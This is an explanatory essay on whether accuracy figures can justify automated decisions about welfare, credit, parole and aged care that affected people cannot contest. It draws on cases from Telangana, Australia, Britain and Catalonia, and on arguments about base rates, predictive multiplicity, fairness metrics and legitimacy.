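# Can high accuracy justify automated decisions that people cannot contest?

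## What is the disagreement about?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, such as who receives a welfare benefit, a loan, a job interview or bail. Governments and companies that rely on it often answer complaints with test results, especially the share of cases the software decides correctly. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists accept those results but still object, because people the software judges wrongly may have no way to get the mistake corrected. Others think a low enough error rate is a good answer to that objection, and possibly the best one available.

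Suppose a woman applies for subsidised food, and a state agency turns her down because its software has wrongly linked her household to a car, which makes it ineligible. The agency reports that its software is 98 percent accurate. It will not show her the record behind the refusal, and the clerk at the counter has no power to change the entry. The accuracy figure may well be correct, but it does not help her get the food.

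Her case is hypothetical, but the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) describes a very similar real one, that of Bismillah Bee, a widow in the Indian city of Hyderabad. The state of Telangana checks applicants with Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from up to 30 government databases. The system confused Bee's husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car, and in 2021 officials rejected the family's application. The officials could have overruled the software by giving reasons and evidence, but they did not. Bee, with help from a non-profit, then traced the car to its real owner. The officials agreed that the algorithm had made an error but refused her again, this time wrongly claiming that her family's income was too high. In January 2024 she was still waiting. The government had described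 the technology as "high precision" and said that it attached a vehicle or a house to the wrong person in less than five percent of cases.

### The terms

An automated decision is a decision about a person made by software, or made nominally by a human who follows the software's output in nearly every case. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) uses a broader definition that includes systems that automate only part of the process. The narrower definition focuses on people who have no human decision-maker to argue with.

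Australia's funding of care at home is a clear example of a nominal human decision. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has sorted older people into funding levels. According to the Australian Department of Health's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), human delegates decide the level, but they must follow the method the rules prescribe. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that, in practice, the assessor who has visited or phoned the person cannot change the level the algorithm assigns, even when clinical judgement supports a different one. Telangana's officials fit the definition less clearly, since they could overrule their software and often chose not to.

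Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that match a reference answer, and somebody has to decide what that answer is. A fairness metric is a statistic that compares a system's outputs or errors across groups of people. For example, it might compare the share of eligible men whom a benefits system turns away with the share of eligible women. A system is calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30 percent of people given a 30 percent risk turn out to have the predicted outcome.

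Fairness measures can conflict. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a result by Kleinberg and colleagues that a score calibrated within each group cannot, in general, also give the groups equal average scores among people with the same outcome. The exceptions are special cases, such as perfect prediction or an outcome that is equally common in each group. An operator can therefore report that a system passes one fairness metric without having shown that the system is fair.

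Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person, meaning the person about whom an institution decides, to challenge a decision and have it corrected if it is wrong. Australia's 2019 draft AI ethics principles called for "an efficient process" by which people could challenge an algorithm's use or output. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 responses to that draft. The respondents agreed that contestability protects individuals but disagreed about what it is. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as providing enough information for a person to demand that the institution revoke a decision. Bee had that information once she had traced the car, but it got her an admission and no rice, which is a reason to keep correction in the definition.

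An explanation alone is not enough for someone to contest a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her because of a thin credit history and high debts relative to her income. She still cannot check whether the lender had her data right or how it treated applicants like her.

Recourse means changing your circumstances to get a better decision next time, for example by paying off a debt before reapplying. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) contrasts recourse, which treats the original decision as valid, with contestability, which starts from the possibility that it was a mistake. Advice on recourse would have been useless to Bee because she could not sell a car she had never owned.

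Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a decision can be mistaken. Suppose a lender is considering a loan application. Its decision is "normatively correct" if it lends to an applicant who would repay or refuses one who would not. The lender cannot observe whether she would repay, so it lends when the probability of repayment, given features such as her salary, is above some threshold. Its decision is "epistemically correct" if it matches what that threshold yields for the true probability. In practice the lender relies on an estimated probability and the data it has on file, and either can be wrong. A lender can therefore follow its own standard and still refuse someone who would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues would let her contest the decision on either ground, provided that she can produce the evidence.

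Accountability is an obligation to give reasons for a decision to a person or body that can judge those reasons and impose consequences. This need not be the person affected by the decision. For example, a minister may answer to parliament for a welfare system even though nobody reads individual complaints about it.

Legitimacy is whether a decision-maker is morally entitled to decide about others, and acceptance is whether people regard the decision-maker or the decision as rightful. Writers use the word "legitimacy" for both. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses it to mean acceptance and argues that good performance does not guarantee acceptance. Stone and Mittelstadt reserve the word for entitlement, and they point out that the public thought well of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until it learned of their misconduct.

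### Three kinds of automation

Automation covers different practices, which raise different objections. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) sort these practices by where the decision rule comes from.

Often people write the rule and programmers turn it into code, as benefits agencies do with eligibility criteria. The software then applies the same rule to everyone, which human clerks often fail to do. But programmers can mistranslate the rule, or decide for themselves what its vague parts mean and so make policy without authorisation. A form may also have no place for the fact that matters. One assessor, filling in a questionnaire about care needs, recorded no foot problems for a person who was an amputee. Telangana's system is mostly of this kind, since its rule about cars is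 short and explicit, although machine learning helped with the identity matching that went wrong. With coded rules, a right answer usually exists on the day of the decision. Bee's family either had a car or did not, and a visit to the house would have done much to establish which.

A school that wants software to mark essays has no such rule to code. It can instead train a model to imitate the marks that teachers gave in the past. Accuracy then means agreement with those teachers. If they were unfair to some pupils, a model that copies the unfairness will count as accurate. A model may also match the teachers' marks using a method they would never accept, such as rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which tends to appear in good essays but does not make an argument coherent. A pupil who contests her mark is disputing a judgement, and a high rate of agreement with earlier judgements is only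 indirect evidence that this one is sound.

In what Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call predictive optimization, an institution derives its decision rule from data about outcomes. It picks something to predict, such as whether borrowers repay, and uses a statistical method to find which features predict it and how much weight to give each. The decisions depend heavily on which outcome the institution picks. Police forces predict arrests because they cannot observe all crime. One healthcare system predicted costs, apparently as a stand-in for medical need, and so underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from extra care. (The chapter also gives a less charitable reading, that the real goal was to cut costs, in which case the objection is to the goal.) Even when the outcome is well chosen, the institution treats people like others who resemble them. A skilled driver with a red sports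 car pays more for insurance because other people with red sports cars have accidents.

Decisions based on predictions are also harder to contest with evidence. A loan applicant cannot prove that she will repay, and if the lender turns her down, nobody finds out whether she would have. Freiesleben and colleagues list other evidence she might bring: false data in her file, relevant facts that the model left out, or predictive multiplicity, which means that several equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person.

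### Evidence about the model, evidence about the decisions

Artifact-level assurance is evidence about the model, such as test scores, bias audits and documentation. Outcome-level assurance is evidence that the decisions people received were right or, where they were wrong, that someone found and corrected them.

Australian health officials defended the aged care tool with evidence about the tool as a whole. In The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, a Mr Comley points to the stages of validation behind the algorithm, but grants that it is hard to say whether the final version is 97 percent the same as the one tested. He also describes a general move in public policy away from "endpoint evaluation of the final product". Validation in stages may be good engineering, but it does not establish whether a particular pensioner got the right level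 of care.

Telangana is the better example of the outcome-level sort. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to conduct field checks on all of the roughly 1.9 million food cards it had cancelled since 2016. According to the Pulitzer Center, 491,899 people applied for re-checking. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent. That figure does not strictly contradict the government's "less than five percent", because the government counted wrong matches across all cases, while the re-check counted approvals among people who had applied. But the re-check identified 15,471 particular applications that deserved approval, and a precision figure cannot identify individual cases.

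Review statistics also provide evidence about outcomes, but it is weaker. Liao reports that by early June 2026 the Australian department had finalised 606 requests for review of the tool's decisions. It had changed 132 decisions and upheld 92, and most of the other requests were withdrawn or failed for lack of legal standing. People who ask for a review are not a random sample of the people assessed, so the tool's overall error rate cannot be determined from these numbers.

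Huang and Grote draw a related contrast between the burden of proof on developers and institutions, who have to show that a model is reliable overall, and the burden on the affected person, who has to detect the error in her own case.

### Three positions

Some hold that accuracy cannot replace contestability, because however rarely an institution makes mistakes, the people bound by its decisions must be able to show when it has made one about them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan come close to this view for decisions that shape people's life chances. They want institutions to validate the accuracy of these decisions, but also to justify the choice of target and give people some way to change the result. To the objection that human minds are black boxes too, they answer that such software mostly replaces bureaucracies, which have procedures for challenge and correction because their staff are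 fallible. They do not make the same demands of every automated decision. For example, when a bank's model misjudges a card payment, the bank bears most of the cost.

Stone and Mittelstadt make a different point, that accuracy concerns how someone uses power and does not settle who is entitled to have it. They say the same about ways of contesting decisions, so on their account an appeals office would not give legitimacy to a decision-maker who had no right to decide.

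The opposing position is that sufficient accuracy can replace an individual's ability to challenge a decision. The legal scholar Aziz Huq defends a version of this in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which finds no general right to have a human decide and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he argues that individual appeals to humans may add mistakes and favour people with money and know-how, so he would rely on mandatory audits or an ombudsman. By "well-calibrated" he means more than statistical calibration, since his reviewers would also ask whether errors fall mainly on vulnerable groups. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) quotes his aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". This side also gives considerable weight to how well the previous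 system performed. Australia introduced its automated aged care tool after the old system had wrongly allocated more than $4 billion, according to AAP's *Minister backs aged care automation likened to robodebt* (robodebt was an earlier Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts by computer).

Another view is that accuracy and contestability improve each other. Stewart argues that when people can access the evidence, they reveal defects that the organisation would not otherwise have found. Accuracy may also support contestability. Lyons and colleagues describe Hirsch and colleagues' design strategies for contestable systems, which begin with testing to make the model more accurate.

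Even a very low error rate cannot refute a claim about what institutions owe the people they bind, though people can reject it on other grounds. Evidence bears more directly on the case for accuracy without individual appeals, which depends on whether human reviewers correct more mistakes than they add and on who manages to reach them. Appeals can make a system more accurate only if someone acts on the errors they reveal. In Bee's case, the officials admitted the error and still refused her the card.

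## What does a high accuracy figure tell the person decided about?

Suppose a welfare agency has 1,000,000 claimants and 1 percent of them commit fraud. It buys software that catches 95 percent of the fraudsters and clears 98 percent of the honest claimants. The software is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 fraudsters and 970,200 of the 990,000 honest claimants, so the agency can truthfully report an accuracy of 97.97 percent.

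The software wrongly flags the other 19,800 honest people. Together with the 9,500 fraudsters it flags, they make a list of 29,300 names, about two-thirds of them innocent. A claimant on the list who hears that the software is 98 percent accurate may well conclude that it is right about 98 percent of the people listed, but it is right about only 32 percent of them. Overall accuracy is high because the software is right about 99.95 percent of the people it clears, who far outnumber those it flags.

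### Base rates

The base rate is the share of a population that has the predicted trait. Here there are 99 honest claimants for every fraudster, so the 2 percent of honest claimants who are wrongly flagged outnumber the 95 percent of fraudsters who are caught. If 10 percent of claimants committed fraud, the same software would flag 95,000 guilty people and 18,000 innocent ones, so 84 percent of the accused would be guilty. Its overall accuracy would fall slightly, to 97.7 percent.

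High accuracy is also easy to get when the outcome is rare. In the example, a program that never flagged anyone would be 99 percent accurate, which is better than the software. A similar problem arose in Catalonia, where prison staff use a risk tool called RisCanvi to help judge who will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, checked its predictions for 1,881 releases in 2019. In 29 percent of cases, the person went back to prison for a new offence within five years. RisCanvi was 71.5 percent accurate, about the same as predicting that nobody reoffends, and it missed 84 percent of the reoffenders. A rival model was 63.6 percent accurate and missed 12 percent of them, but it wrongly marked 47 percent of the non-reoffenders as reoffenders, compared with 5 percent for RisCanvi. Which model is better depends on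 how bad each kind of mistake is, but an accuracy score counts both kinds equally.

An agency can trade one kind of mistake for the other by moving the threshold at which the software flags a claimant. Suppose a higher threshold catches 80 percent of the fraudsters and clears 99.5 percent of the honest claimants. The software now flags 4,950 innocent people instead of 19,800, but misses 2,000 fraudsters instead of 500. Freiesleben and colleagues call the choice of threshold an ethical decision, since whoever makes it decides how many wrong accusations are acceptable.

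A real case similar to the fraud example comes from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit. In 2025 it used travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments at the start of each one. By April 2026 it had found 38 percent of these claimants ineligible. Another 59 percent, or 14,156 people, had either proved eligible or been dropped from the exercise after HMRC checked its payroll records. Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, so the mistaken suspensions affected roughly 0.2 percent of the caseload and would barely have changed an accuracy figure for the whole of it.

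The harm a list like this does depends on how the institution uses it. A list on which most people are innocent can be good enough for deciding whom to write to and still be a very poor basis for stopping payments. When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave claimants at least a month to reply before suspending any payments.

Equal error rates across groups would not help wrongly accused claimants either. Suppose 600,000 of the million claimants are women and 400,000 are men, the fraud rate is the same for both, and the software wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest people in each group. A bias audit that compares those error rates will find no difference. The software has still accused 11,880 innocent women and 7,920 innocent men, a total of 19,800 people, who stay accused unless someone reviews their cases.

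### What the test leaves out

The fraud example stipulates who is guilty, but a real agency has to test its software against a reference label, which may record something other than what the agency cares about. Arrests and healthcare spending are well-known examples of such labels. Even a return to prison does not always mean reoffending, because courts are slow and a person can finish one sentence and then return for a crime committed before that sentence began. Singh and Castillo had to turn a complicated set of legal rules into a labelling program, and they revised it until its labels matched those of researchers at the Catalan justice department. Other risk tools, such as COMPAS in the United States, use re-arrest as the label, so high accuracy there means that the tool predicts arrests well.

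Institutions can also read more into a prediction than the label supports. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* gives the example of an employer whose model predicts how long people stay in a job. The employer rejects an applicant because he takes her low forecast as a sign that she lacks diligence. But people also leave jobs because the conditions are bad or because they have better offers, so even a model that predicted departures perfectly would give the employer no evidence about her diligence.

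Often the reference answer exists only for some of the people, a problem known as selective labels. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 570 of those borrowers repay. Then 95 percent of its approvals were correct. If none of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, the lender decided 97 percent of all applications correctly. If all of them would have repaid, the figure is 57 percent. The lender's records are consistent with both figures and everything in between, because it has no evidence about the applicants it refused. It could get some by approving a random sample of the people its model would reject, though it would lose money on some of those loans.

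Labels that arrive late have a similar effect. Nobody can know that a released prisoner has stayed out for five years until the five years are over. For releases between 2015 and 2018, Singh and Castillo's training data therefore contained 1,958 reoffenders and no one else.

Predictions can also help to bring about what they predict. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe an employment office that predicts who will be out of work for a long time and uses the predictions to decide who gets a place on a training course. Suppose that 100 jobseekers would each have a 60 percent chance of finding work with a course and a 30 percent chance without one. The office predicts that all 100 will stay unemployed, decides that training would be wasted on them, and gives the places to others. About 70 stay unemployed, so the prediction is right about 70 percent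 of the time. If the office had given them the courses, about 40 would have stayed unemployed, and the same prediction would have been right only about 40 percent of the time. Zezulka and Genin found a similar pattern in an earlier study of Swiss administrative data, in which high-risk workers were less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most from them.

Acting on an accurate prediction can also make it wrong. A model built on hospital records from Pittsburgh rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than the others. This was correct for the patients in the records, because doctors had sent the asthmatics straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the score to decide whom to send home, they would have withdrawn the treatment that made it correct. Someone would have noticed the deaths, but a self-fulfilling prediction goes on looking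 accurate for as long as the office uses it. Zezulka and Genin propose that institutions predict what would happen to a person under each available option. For the jobseeker, that means estimating how much a course would improve her chances.

Finally, an accuracy figure does not reflect changes that happen after the test. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) imagine a state that removes the minimum driving age and licenses anyone a model rates as a low accident risk. The developers have no data on drivers under 16, and because accidents are rare, they train the model on speeding violations. Once the model is in use, families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who pass come to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks.

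Two British benefit checks found a smaller share of genuine problems in use than in their pilots. HMRC's pilot had found 54 percent of the matched claimants ineligible, against 38 percent in the later rollout. For Housing Benefit, Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that about two in three flagged claimants in the pilot were receiving the wrong amount, but only one in three after three years of use. (Big Brother Watch is a group that campaigns against surveillance. It got the later figure from the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefit.)

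The data matching does not explain all of HMRC's decline in accuracy. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff but ended up with temporary ones. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them, so it dropped the check from the start of the process. It also searched five years of travel records, where the pilot had searched one. The flight data included people who booked but never travelled, and made residents of Northern Ireland who flew out and came home through Ireland look like emigrants. When complaints mounted, HMRC also changed how it determined the correct answer, by letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence, in which case some of the claimants recorded as "eligible" may not have been.

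### Equally accurate models that disagree

If two models assess the same ten loan applicants, and the first is wrong about Amina and Ben while the second is wrong about Carla and Dev, both are 80 percent accurate, yet they disagree about four of the ten people. This is called predictive multiplicity, and it can occur whenever models make mistakes, because different models can make them about different people. In the fraud example, a second supplier could offer software with identical error rates that flags 19,800 innocent claimants for fraud, none of whom the first supplier's software flagged. The treatment of 39,600 honest people would then depend on which product the agency bought.

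Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, trace the disagreement between similarly accurate models to choices that every developer has to make, such as which data to use and what kind of model to train. They propose measuring this disagreement for each person with a conflict ratio. To calculate it, a developer trains many models of similar accuracy, counts the yes and no answers for that person, and divides the smaller count by the total. The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly.

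The ratio also gives a minimum for the chance of a mistake. If 30 out of 100 equally good models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse her, at least 30 of them are wrong by the lender's own standard, whichever answer is right. A lender that has in effect picked one of the 100 at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of having picked a model that gets her wrong, however accurate the models are overall. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a general version of this.

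Singh and Castillo built 78 models of reoffending with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of the people released in 2019, and at least one model's prediction differed for the rest. This was much less disagreement than the theoretical worst case, and it mostly affected people close to the line between the two predictions. Two models drawn at random from the 78 made the same prediction about a given person 91 percent of the time.

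These numbers depend on which models the researchers compare. Singh and Castillo only included models that met certain requirements. For example, progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's risk. They suspect that these requirements reduced the disagreement between models. Frohnapfel and colleagues show how easy it is to miss such disagreement. They generated artificial data in which half the cases were truly unpredictable, then trained 10,000 models on a single sample of it. The models agreed far too often. Training 200 models on varied samples revealed most of the disagreement.

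Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the single models their search started from, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly marked as reoffenders from 43 to 28 percent. But it also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 percent, which puts the public at greater risk.

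Disagreement between models matters less if the people using them have real discretion. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two similarly accurate models for admissions at a selective American university. The models placed more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Tenths are a finer scale than yes or no, so this figure is not comparable with the one from Catalonia. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chances. The officers also read essays and references, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically. An Australian aged care assessor cannot change the level that the algorithm assigns, and so cannot prevent the choice between two such models from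 affecting the outcome.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it may appear, because they can all make the same mistake. Any model given the record that wrongly listed Bismillah Bee's husband as a car owner would have classed the family as ineligible for a food card.

Systems that use large language models can also answer the same question differently on different tries. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on single tries, but their chance of answering all four variants correctly on all four tries averaged only 86 percent.

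If each try were independent and had a 97 percent chance of success, all sixteen would succeed just 61 percent of the time. The models did better than that because their failures were concentrated on certain questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. If a model misreads a person's application, resubmitting the same form is useless when the failure is of the first kind, and the outcome depends partly on luck when it is of the second.

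Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that some model had failed, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the 86 percent is not an estimate of how reliably language models decide benefit claims. The benchmark is better evidence of how much a single-try score can hide. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole families.

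### What it means to say that a system "is fair"

Kleinberg and colleagues identified a conflict between fairness metrics that extends to error rates. When young and old people reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that is calibrated within each group generally cannot also have equal error rates. Equal error rates would mean that a young person who will not reoffend is no more likely to get a high score than an old person who will not.

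In Singh and Castillo's data, 50 percent of prisoners under 30 reoffended, compared with 36 percent of those aged 30 or over. If a calibrated score puts everyone at either 70 percent or 20 percent risk, each group's base rate determines how many of 1,000 people from that group are at each level.

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 360 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 640 |
| Scored at 70 percent | 600 | 320 |
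| Of these, do not reoffend | 180 | 96 |
| Scored at 20 percent | 400 | 680 |
| Of these, reoffend | 80 | 136 |
| Non-reoffenders with the high score | 36% | 15% |
| Reoffenders with the low score | 16% | 38% |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet a young person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely as an older one to be scored as high risk. The younger group has more reoffenders, so more of its members must have the high score for the group's average score to match its reoffending rate. Three in ten people with that score do not reoffend, so the younger group has more non-reoffenders scored as high risk, out of fewer non-reoffenders in total.

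Now suppose the designers equalise the error rates. The system flags 70 percent of the reoffenders and 30 percent of the non-reoffenders in each group. Among the young it flags 350 reoffenders and 150 others, so 70 percent of those flagged reoffend. Among the older group it flags 252 reoffenders and 192 others, so only 57 percent of those flagged reoffend. A judge who treats a flag as the same warning for everyone will be too hard on the older prisoners.

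The arithmetic behind this is short. In any group, the ratio of correct flags to false ones is

(share of reoffenders flagged ÷ share of non-reoffenders flagged) × (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders).

If the first factor is the same in both groups and the second differs, the ratio must also differ, unless there are no false flags. Better data can reduce the errors, but it cannot remove the conflict unless it eliminates them entirely.

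An institution that says its system "is fair" has therefore chosen a metric, and people can reasonably ask which one and why. A young prisoner who would not reoffend has good reason to care about the 36 and 15 percent figures, while a parole board has good reason to want a score that matches the actual reoffending rate. The test results don't settle which metric to use, because that depends on which mistakes matter more in that setting.

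Neither choice shows that the system treated any particular person correctly. With the lowest-score rule, Singh and Castillo reduced the largest difference between any two groups in the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged to half a percentage point, but the rule still wrongly flagged about 28 percent of non-reoffenders.

### Human decisions have the same defects

Defenders of automation can accept all of this and answer that human officials are no better. Wang and colleagues, who regard decisions based on this kind of prediction as illegitimate by default, concede that human judgment is noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. An investigator who wrongly suspects 2 percent of honest claimants will also accuse 19,800 people in a million. Loan officers never learn what happened to the applicants they turned away, and a caseworker who gives up on a jobseeker may help cause the failure she predicted.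 Officials also disagree with one another, so a claimant's result can depend on which of them handles her file.

*Humanity's First Exam* reports a test in which four people answered each family's original question with only pen and paper. Individually, they were right 91 percent of the time, less often than the best models. All four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions, or 63 percent, even though Kelly and colleagues had already discarded every question that fewer than three of the four could answer. The best five models had a 94 to 98 percent chance of answering a question correctly four times in a row. Puzzles are very different from casework, but the result is a reason not to assume that human clerks are consistent.

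Institutions rarely measure how often their clerks make mistakes. An agency can run its software over thousands of old cases and count the errors, but to measure its clerks it would have to pay several of them to decide the same files independently. Critics are therefore being unfair when they compare the software's published error rate with human decisions whose error rate is unmeasured. HMRC provides a partial comparison, though its older methods also drew on data. In the pilot, 61 percent of the enquiries it opened found an ineligible claim, compared with 50 percent for its other Child Benefit checks.

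In field studies, human discretion has reduced racial disparities in one place and worsened them in another. Lee and colleagues cite research on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. If staff had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation would have been 20 percent. Workers using their own judgment reduced it to 9 percent. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

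The reply is a good answer to anyone who rejects software merely because it makes mistakes. But it does not change what the accuracy figure means for a claimant on the agency's list, where two-thirds of the people are still innocent. A comparison on old files can also leave out part of what a human official does. If the clerk whom the software replaced used to telephone people before stopping their money, she cleared up some wrong suspicions before acting on them, and a fair test would have to take that into account.

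## Why might accuracy not be enough to make a decision legitimate?

More accurate software would answer many complaints about a welfare agency's automated decisions. But even if the agency could prove that its software made fewer mistakes than its clerks had, several philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists would deny that this gave it the right to make the software's decisions binding. Their reasons differ and call for different remedies. Some support creating an appeals office, but others would apply even if the agency already had an excellent one.

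### The right to decide

The argument from authority is the shortest:

- Being good at a decision does not entitle anyone to make it for other people.
- A high accuracy figure shows at most that an institution is good at a decision.
- Therefore a high accuracy figure does not show that the institution is entitled to make it.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks who holds a given power, how they use it and what they use it for. Stone and Mittelstadt adopt these questions and treat accuracy as part of the "how". They use an example to show that accuracy does not settle who should hold the power. In their example, you are much better with money than a friend. You have an excellent investment record and you care about her, while she spends on impulse and likes risky investments. She would be better off if you ran her finances, but that does not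 entitle you to run them.

Most people will agree about the friend, but the money is hers, so she already has the right to decide. A benefits claimant has no similar right to rule on her own eligibility. Someone else has to, and it is less obvious that skill is irrelevant when choosing among outsiders. Stone and Mittelstadt give an example that fits better when they ask why Magistrate Smith may set a defendant's bail and Joe may not. If Joe turned out to predict reoffending better than Smith does, that would be a good reason to consult Joe, or even to make him a magistrate, but he couldn't set anyone's bail until somebody with the power to appoint him had done so.

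On this view, good results can justify a use of power without making the government that holds it legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt think South Africa's apartheid government had no right to govern, but that the benefit of enforcing its laws against murder made it permissible to do so.

Other philosophers think that good results can give someone the right to decide. According to Joseph Raz's "normal justification thesis", one person has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the first person's directives than by relying on her own judgment. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, so he can agree about the friend's money. Richard Arneson goes further and thinks that any right to rule, including a democratic government's, depends on producing better results than the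 feasible alternatives.

The title of Himma's *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* (2007) is the everyday objection to Raz. Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. The thesis is also mainly about when people ought to obey. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, distinguishes a state's power to create duties from its permission to issue and enforce commands. An agency that refuses someone a food card needs something closer to the permission. Lazar argues, against Arneson, that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator. Arneson could reply that dictators seldom stay wise, and Lazar also thinks illegitimate power is unlikely to serve people well in the long run. Our dislike of dictators may therefore be partly a judgement about their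 usual results.

Even if Raz is right, high overall accuracy does not give a system authority over everyone. His test applies to each person separately, and people who know more about a matter than the authority does have less reason to defer to it. Bismillah Bee knew whether her husband owned a car. Telangana could not just take her word for it, since a dishonest applicant would have said the same. But the system's success with other families gave her no reason to believe it about her own. Arneson's view suits defenders of accuracy better, because he judges institutions by their overall results. But those results include what happens to people after a mistake, so he has a reason to want appeals if they correct more errors than they add, at a reasonable cost.

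The argument from authority does little to support contestability, because ways of contesting decisions also come under "how". Stone and Mittelstadt assume that powers the law has already granted need no fresh justification, so a lender or employer that uses software within existing law may be entitled to decide. They are more concerned about new powers. For example, Northpointe, the company that built COMPAS, gained influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt think legislatures could authorise such power as they authorise insurers, by setting limits and leaving technical decisions to experts. None of this would have helped Bee, who needed Telangana to correct her file and did not dispute its right to run a food programme.

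### Reasons that people can examine

A second argument is about what an institution has to be able to show:

- An institution with serious power over people must be able to show that it follows proper procedures and decides on good grounds.
- An accuracy figure shows how often the results are right, but not how the institution reaches them.
- Therefore an institution that can offer only an accuracy figure has not shown what it must.

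In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who thinks institutions make officials give reasons because nobody can observe an official's thinking. A caseworker's written reasons may not describe how she actually reached her decision, but a supervisor can still check whether they are true and relevant.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan want procedures of this kind to guard against arbitrary decisions, and they take two senses of "arbitrary" from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. In the first sense, a decision is arbitrary if the institution applies its rules inconsistently, so that similar people get different results and nobody can plan ahead. Software usually helps to reduce this inconsistency. In the second, a decision is arbitrary if the rule has no good basis, even when the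 institution applies it consistently, as when a coach picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes.

The coach's rule could nevertheless be accurate. Suppose the only shoe shop in town sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with big feet are faster. Picking people in blue shoes will then produce a fast team. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think many people would still find the rule foolish or objectionable, because the colour of a shoe does not make anyone slow. The rule will also stop being accurate if a second shop opens, and the coach may not notice. Even while the rule is accurate overall, a slow runner in blue shoes gets a place ahead of a fast one in red, and if the coach considers only colour, the fast runner cannot use her speed to argue for a place.

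Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, are sceptical that people have a general right to non-arbitrary decisions. They consider a borrower who would have repaid but was turned down by a lender's software. The mistake alone does not make the lender's method arbitrary, since every method makes mistakes. She would have to show that another method would have served the lender's own aims better. Her complaint would then be that the lender owed it to her to be better at making money, and Creel and Hellman see no such duty. They do accept that an employer who advertises certain criteria may owe it to applicants to use them, and that criminal justice carries its own duties of accuracy. They also think explanations can help reveal racial discrimination or let a borrower point out that she never filed for bankruptcy, but these uses do not depend on a general right to non-arbitrary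 decisions.

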